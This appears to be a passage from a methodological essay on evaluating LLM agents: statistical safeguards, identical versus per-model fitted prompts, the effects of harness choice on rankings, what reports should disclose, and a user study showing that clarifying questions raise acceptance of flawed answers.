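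The formulas so far assume that the tasks are independent, but incomplete versions of the same original task are not, and neither are repeated runs of one version. Treating each original task, with all its versions and runs, as a single cluster corrects for this. Miller found that in one reading test where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

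When an evaluator compares many models, some pair will probably look different by chance, since even six models form 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired test to any number of models on the same tasks, so an evaluator can test whether the models differ at all before comparing pairs. Choosing a few contrasts before the runs also reduces the risk of a chance finding.

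*A Calibrated Instrument* uses two further safeguards that would suit this design. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under the same condition. Here an evaluator could run the no-channel condition twice and treat the second run as a new condition. If the second run appeared to gain 4 points, any other 4-point gain in the study could also be noise. The second safeguard is to set in advance the largest difference that will count as none. Without such a limit, a non-significant difference between two models' gains may only mean that the test had too few tasks.

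## One prompt for every model or a prompt fitted to each

Most evaluations report one score per model, so the evaluator has to decide whether to give every model the same prompt or change the wording for models that respond badly to it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues changed the wording only for Qwen 3 Coder. An evaluator who runs every model under all six conditions avoids this choice, because each model gets every prompt.

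### The case for identical prompts

An evaluator who uses the same prompt for every model can't use the wording to help one model more than another. Tuning prompts means deciding which models to spend the most time on, how many wordings to try and when to stop. A developer comparing its own model with a rival's will probably find the right wording for its own model sooner, even when acting in good faith.

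Tuning a prompt can also raise a model's score without improving its performance. Suppose five prompts suit a model equally well, and its score varies by chance from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. If each prompt is run once, the best of the five scores will be about 2.3 points above the model's true level on average. Comparing that score with another model's score from a single run favors the first model by the same amount. Choosing the prompt on separate practice tasks removes this bias, but the first model's prompt has still received more work.

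The evaluator may also want to test compliance. An agent that skips an instruction to ask first has failed its user, and a fitted prompt hides that failure. On this view, Qwen's skipped questions were a result to report, and strengthening its prompt spared it a penalty that the other models still faced when they skipped the step.

Evaluators can also reuse a fixed prompt for the next model without making any new decisions. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the whole harness. They accept a comparison between models only if all the models use the same specified harness, or if the evaluator crosses several models with several harnesses.

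### The case for fitted prompts

One reason to fit the prompt to each model is that the same wording can affect models differently. In Ambig-SWE, the same encouragement made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask questions far more often and Deepseek-v2 far less often. A common prompt therefore favours the models that respond well to it, and the evaluator's choice of wording may decide the ranking. The evaluator also has to develop that wording on some model, so the "common" prompt may already be fitted to that model.

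The choice between a shared prompt and a fitted one matters most for claims about what a model can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort at elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have badly underestimated the model.

Evaluators seldom have time to put equal effort into every model. Starace notes that METR, which measures AI capabilities, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its study of the length of tasks AI can complete, and did lighter work for the rest. A score gap between a carefully fitted model and a lightly fitted one partly reflects this difference in engineering effort. The evaluator is also testing the fitted prompt, so the ranking applies to pairs of a model and a prompt.

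### Comparing models and comparing systems

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats using one prompt for every model and fitting a prompt to each as two different comparisons, both legitimate. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in one shared set-up, the 4-point gap is evidence about the models under that set-up. If someone optimised a separate agent around each model, the gap is between two complete systems, and the better system may contain the weaker model.

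An evaluator therefore has to declare a candidate boundary and a condition policy. The candidate boundary determines which components are being compared, either the model alone or the model with its prompts, memory and tools. The condition policy determines whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed, has the same meaning for every candidate, or varies on purpose. Any material difference that these declarations don't cover is a confound.

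"The same meaning" allows some differences in wording. For example, OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls requires a tool's description to mark every field as required and to allow an empty value for fields meant to be optional, while Google's Gemini supports only part of the standard format. An evaluator may therefore have to describe a question tool differently to OpenAI's models and to Gemini. Zhu and colleagues would still accept this as a comparison of models if the rules for translating the description are fixed and public.

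Qwen's extra phase is harder to classify. Only Qwen's Ambig-SWE prompt ruled out exploring the code first, though one could otherwise call the two prompts two wordings of a single instruction, with the firmer one for a model that needs it. Zhu and colleagues say that a comparison of models has to hold constant how an agent interleaves planning and acting. If the evaluator optimises that strategy separately for each candidate, they call the result a comparison of systems.

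By that standard, the extra phase makes this a comparison of systems, and an uneven one, because the researchers adapted the prompt for only one model. An accurate label would be "Qwen 3 Coder with a separate question phase against Claude Sonnet 4 with the standard prompt".

A mandatory step worded the same for every model changes only the models' side of the interaction, but it restricts what the score can measure. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that a score supports a claim about a model's capability only if the model makes the decisions the benchmark is meant to measure. Otherwise, they say, the evaluator should return those decisions to the model or relabel the score as a system's performance. By this rule, a score obtained with a mandatory step can support claims about how models choose questions and use the answers,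 but not about whether they decide to ask.

Their main experiment is an extreme example of how equal treatment can hide differences between models. Agents had to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. In the standard harness, the software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, seven models from Claude Fable 5 down to GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B submitted identical data and all scored a perfect 1.0 for accuracy. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored 0. A required question does far less of the model's work, but the same trade-off applies.

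A fixed rule for fitting prompts could keep most of the benefits of both approaches. Before any test, the evaluator writes three prompts of increasing firmness that reveal the same facts and allow the same exploration. Every model starts with the mildest prompt and moves to a firmer one only if it asks a question on fewer than 90% of 50 practice tasks. The models may end up with different wordings, but each goes through the same procedure with the same effort, and outsiders can check why its prompt was chosen. A model with a true ask rate of exactly 90% would miss the threshold by chance about four times in ten, so the evaluator should run borderline models with both the current prompt and the next one. The rule equalises how often models ask, but not when they ask or how good their questions are.

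### How unequally the same instruction acts

The case for fitting depends on how much a shared instruction's effect varies between models. A small test at Oxford is the most direct evidence outside the studies of ask rates. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, gave three models the same four system prompts:

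- Plain: answer the request.
- Clarification first: point out anything missing and get it from the user before answering.
- Plan and confirm: propose a plan and wait for the user's approval.
- Checking aids: answer, and also state assumptions, uncertainty and ways to check the answer.

Each model responded to 15 medical, legal and technical requests under each prompt, producing 180 transcripts. Twelve of the 15 requests were incomplete. Two coders who did not know which prompt had been used rated how well the model dealt with missing details, from 0 to 2, and the lower rating counted. The table shows the averages for the incomplete requests.

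| Model | Plain | Clarification first | Plan and confirm | Checking aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The evidence that the clarification prompt itself affects models differently is weak. The prompt raised Opus's average by 0.42 and GPT-4o's by 0.17, and left Llama's unchanged. Each average covers 12 transcripts. Opus's total rose from 3 points to 8 out of a possible 24, and as few as three transcripts could account for that increase. The researchers report no separate test of the clarification prompt against the plain one. Their significant result for Opus (p = 0.0017) covers all four prompts and is probably due mostly to the plan-and-confirm prompt, which drew more clarification from Opus than the clarification prompt did.

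The contrast is much clearer for the prompt that asked for checking aids. On a second scale, which measures how much an answer helps the user verify it, Opus rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00 on all 12 requests, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the effect of a system prompt depends on the model. Their results support that, but GPT-4o is about two years older than Opus 4.7, and models of the same generation might differ less.

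Starace's own experiment is much larger and compares whole harnesses. Five models attempted questions from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web research and reading files, with three attempts per question. One harness was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. A second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In a third, the model wrote a full plan, which was then carried out under a fresh prompt.

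Switching the harness from ReAct to the planner, actor and rater moved Claude Opus 4.7 from last of three models to first on the harder questions. With ReAct, Opus answered 56% correctly, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 69% and GPT-5.5 at about 76%. With the planner, actor and rater, it scored 84%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 78% and Gemini at 75%.

Two problems weaken this result. A fault in Anthropic's service ended many of Opus's runs early, and the 84% score excludes those runs. If they count as failures, Opus scores about 70% and stays last, and the gap between its best and worst harness shrinks from 28 points to 14. The fault involved errors in fetching web pages, so the lost runs may have been on harder questions than the rest, in which case a fair score would be between 70% and 84%. ReAct also came with different tools, a full web browser but no text editor, so the loop may not account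 for the whole difference.

The other two harnesses had the same tools but still suited different models. Gemini rose from 75% to 86% on the harder questions when it planned first and then executed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst with that harness on the easier questions, scoring 23%, about half its best score. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions Opus, the most capable Claude model in the study, depended on it most. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the choice of harness will matter less as models improve.

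Zhang and colleagues, who ran the trade-data experiment, also ran a much smaller trial of three models on 15 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with four harness settings. Changing only the setting lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one setting and came last under another. But repeating one of Sonnet's runs with nothing changed moved its score by 0.133, or two tasks, and none of the differences between settings was significant. On this evidence alone, an evaluator would have no good reason to give GPT-4o its own setting.

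*Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports that agreement between harnesses varies widely across benchmarks. It is lowest, at 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577), on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, and highest, at 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947), on CORE-Bench Hard, which covers scientific code. Both estimates are imprecise, but their intervals don't overlap. So on some benchmarks a single shared harness gives much the same ranking as any other, while on others the choice of harness may largely determine the ranking.

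The study also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks its candidates, again on a scale of 0 to 1. For fixed pairs of model and harness, the figures were 0.935 to 0.994. For the underlying models, they were 0.148 to 0.841. Extra tasks can't close this gap. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA² / n),

where σ_M² is the variance due to differences between models that persist across harnesses, σ_MA² is the variance due to particular models suiting particular harnesses, and n is the number of harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web the limit is 0.153, barely above the current 0.148. By the formula, reaching 0.75 would take about 17 times as many harnesses. That is the worst of the nine benchmarks for which *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports these figures, and the estimate is rough.

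Nobody has made the same calculation for prompts about asking questions, but the same reasoning applies to wordings as to harnesses. If two or three wordings rank the models in the same order, the choice between identical and fitted prompts hardly matters. If they don't, neither a single common prompt nor a single fitted one gives a reliable ranking. Starace similarly recommends running at least one alternative harness to check whether a headline score is fragile.

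### What a report has to disclose

Either approach can produce useful results if readers can see what each model received. Zhu and colleagues list a minimum for any agent score: what the candidate includes, which parts were fixed or varied, the versions of all the software, the budgets and retry rules, and the uncertainty. An evaluation in which agents can ask questions needs some further details:

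- the exact prompt for each model and for the simulated user, with every difference between models marked
- which models got a changed prompt, why, and how many other wordings the evaluator tried
- each model's ask rate in the scored runs, with the number and timing of its questions
- the limits on steps and questions for each model
- each changed model's score on the same tasks with and without the change
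- runs that ended for technical reasons, separately from wrong answers.

The last item matters because a provider's content filter or a software fault can end a run before the model has had a fair chance to complete the task. In Starace's study, the gap between Opus's best and worst harness changed by 14 points depending on how such runs were handled.

The score without the change is the most informative item on the list, because it lets readers see whether a model's rank depends on the change. Ideally, at least one other model should also run with both prompts. Zhu and colleagues recommend a similar check when a benchmark changes version, in which some of the same models run on both versions to see whether all the scores move by a similar amount. If they do, old and new results can appear as one linked series, but if some models' scores move much more than others, the two sets need separate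 rankings. Ambig-SWE reports both prompts, the reason for the change and the step limits, but not a score without the change.

The conclusion should name the condition too. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest replacing a claim such as "model M is aligned" with one that names the model, the prompt and tools around it, and the setting. For a model that got a firmer prompt, an invented example might read: "Model B asked on 55% of tasks and solved 34% with the common prompt. With a separate question phase, it asked on 98% and solved 46%." Someone choosing a model for a product with a fixed prompt would look at the 34%, while someone able to build a question phase into the product would look at the 46%. Zhu and colleagues recommend ranking models and systems separately, so on a leaderboard the 34% belongs in the model ranking and the 46% in the system ranking.

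### Required questions and real users

Even a fully disclosed score doesn't measure how useful the questions would be in practice, because people also behave differently after answering them. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. For half the people, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before it answered. The researchers had prepared the assistant's answers in advance, and two of the three answers each person saw broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, an answer might let someone install the lock themselves, as they wanted, but have it delivered in two weeks when they needed it within one.

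People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood, but they spent less time on its response (an average of 55.0 seconds, compared with 80.7) and accepted flawed answers unchanged more often (52%, compared with 39%). The questions seem to have made people readier to accept any answer, since acceptance of correct answers also rose, from 61% to 76%. Some of the increase in acceptance was justified, because the answers now matched people's stated preferences. People named the flaw in 30% of flawed answers, down from 38%, but that difference was not significant.

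People also accepted flawed answers more often when the flaw was on a topic the assistant had asked about (60%, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere). Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. Their participants had nothing personal at stake, so people may check more carefully when a mistake would affect them.

At these acceptance rates, questions have to reduce the number of flawed answers by more than a quarter (39/52 = 0.75) for users to accept fewer of them. In *Ask or Assume?*, a compulsory question cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's unsolved issues from 45.2% to 29.6%, or by about a third. If programmers accepted flawed code at the same rates, they would accept a bad fix for 15% of all issues instead of 18%. In PersonaCUABench, requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question left its task completion about the same, so at these rates its users would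 accept more flawed work than before.
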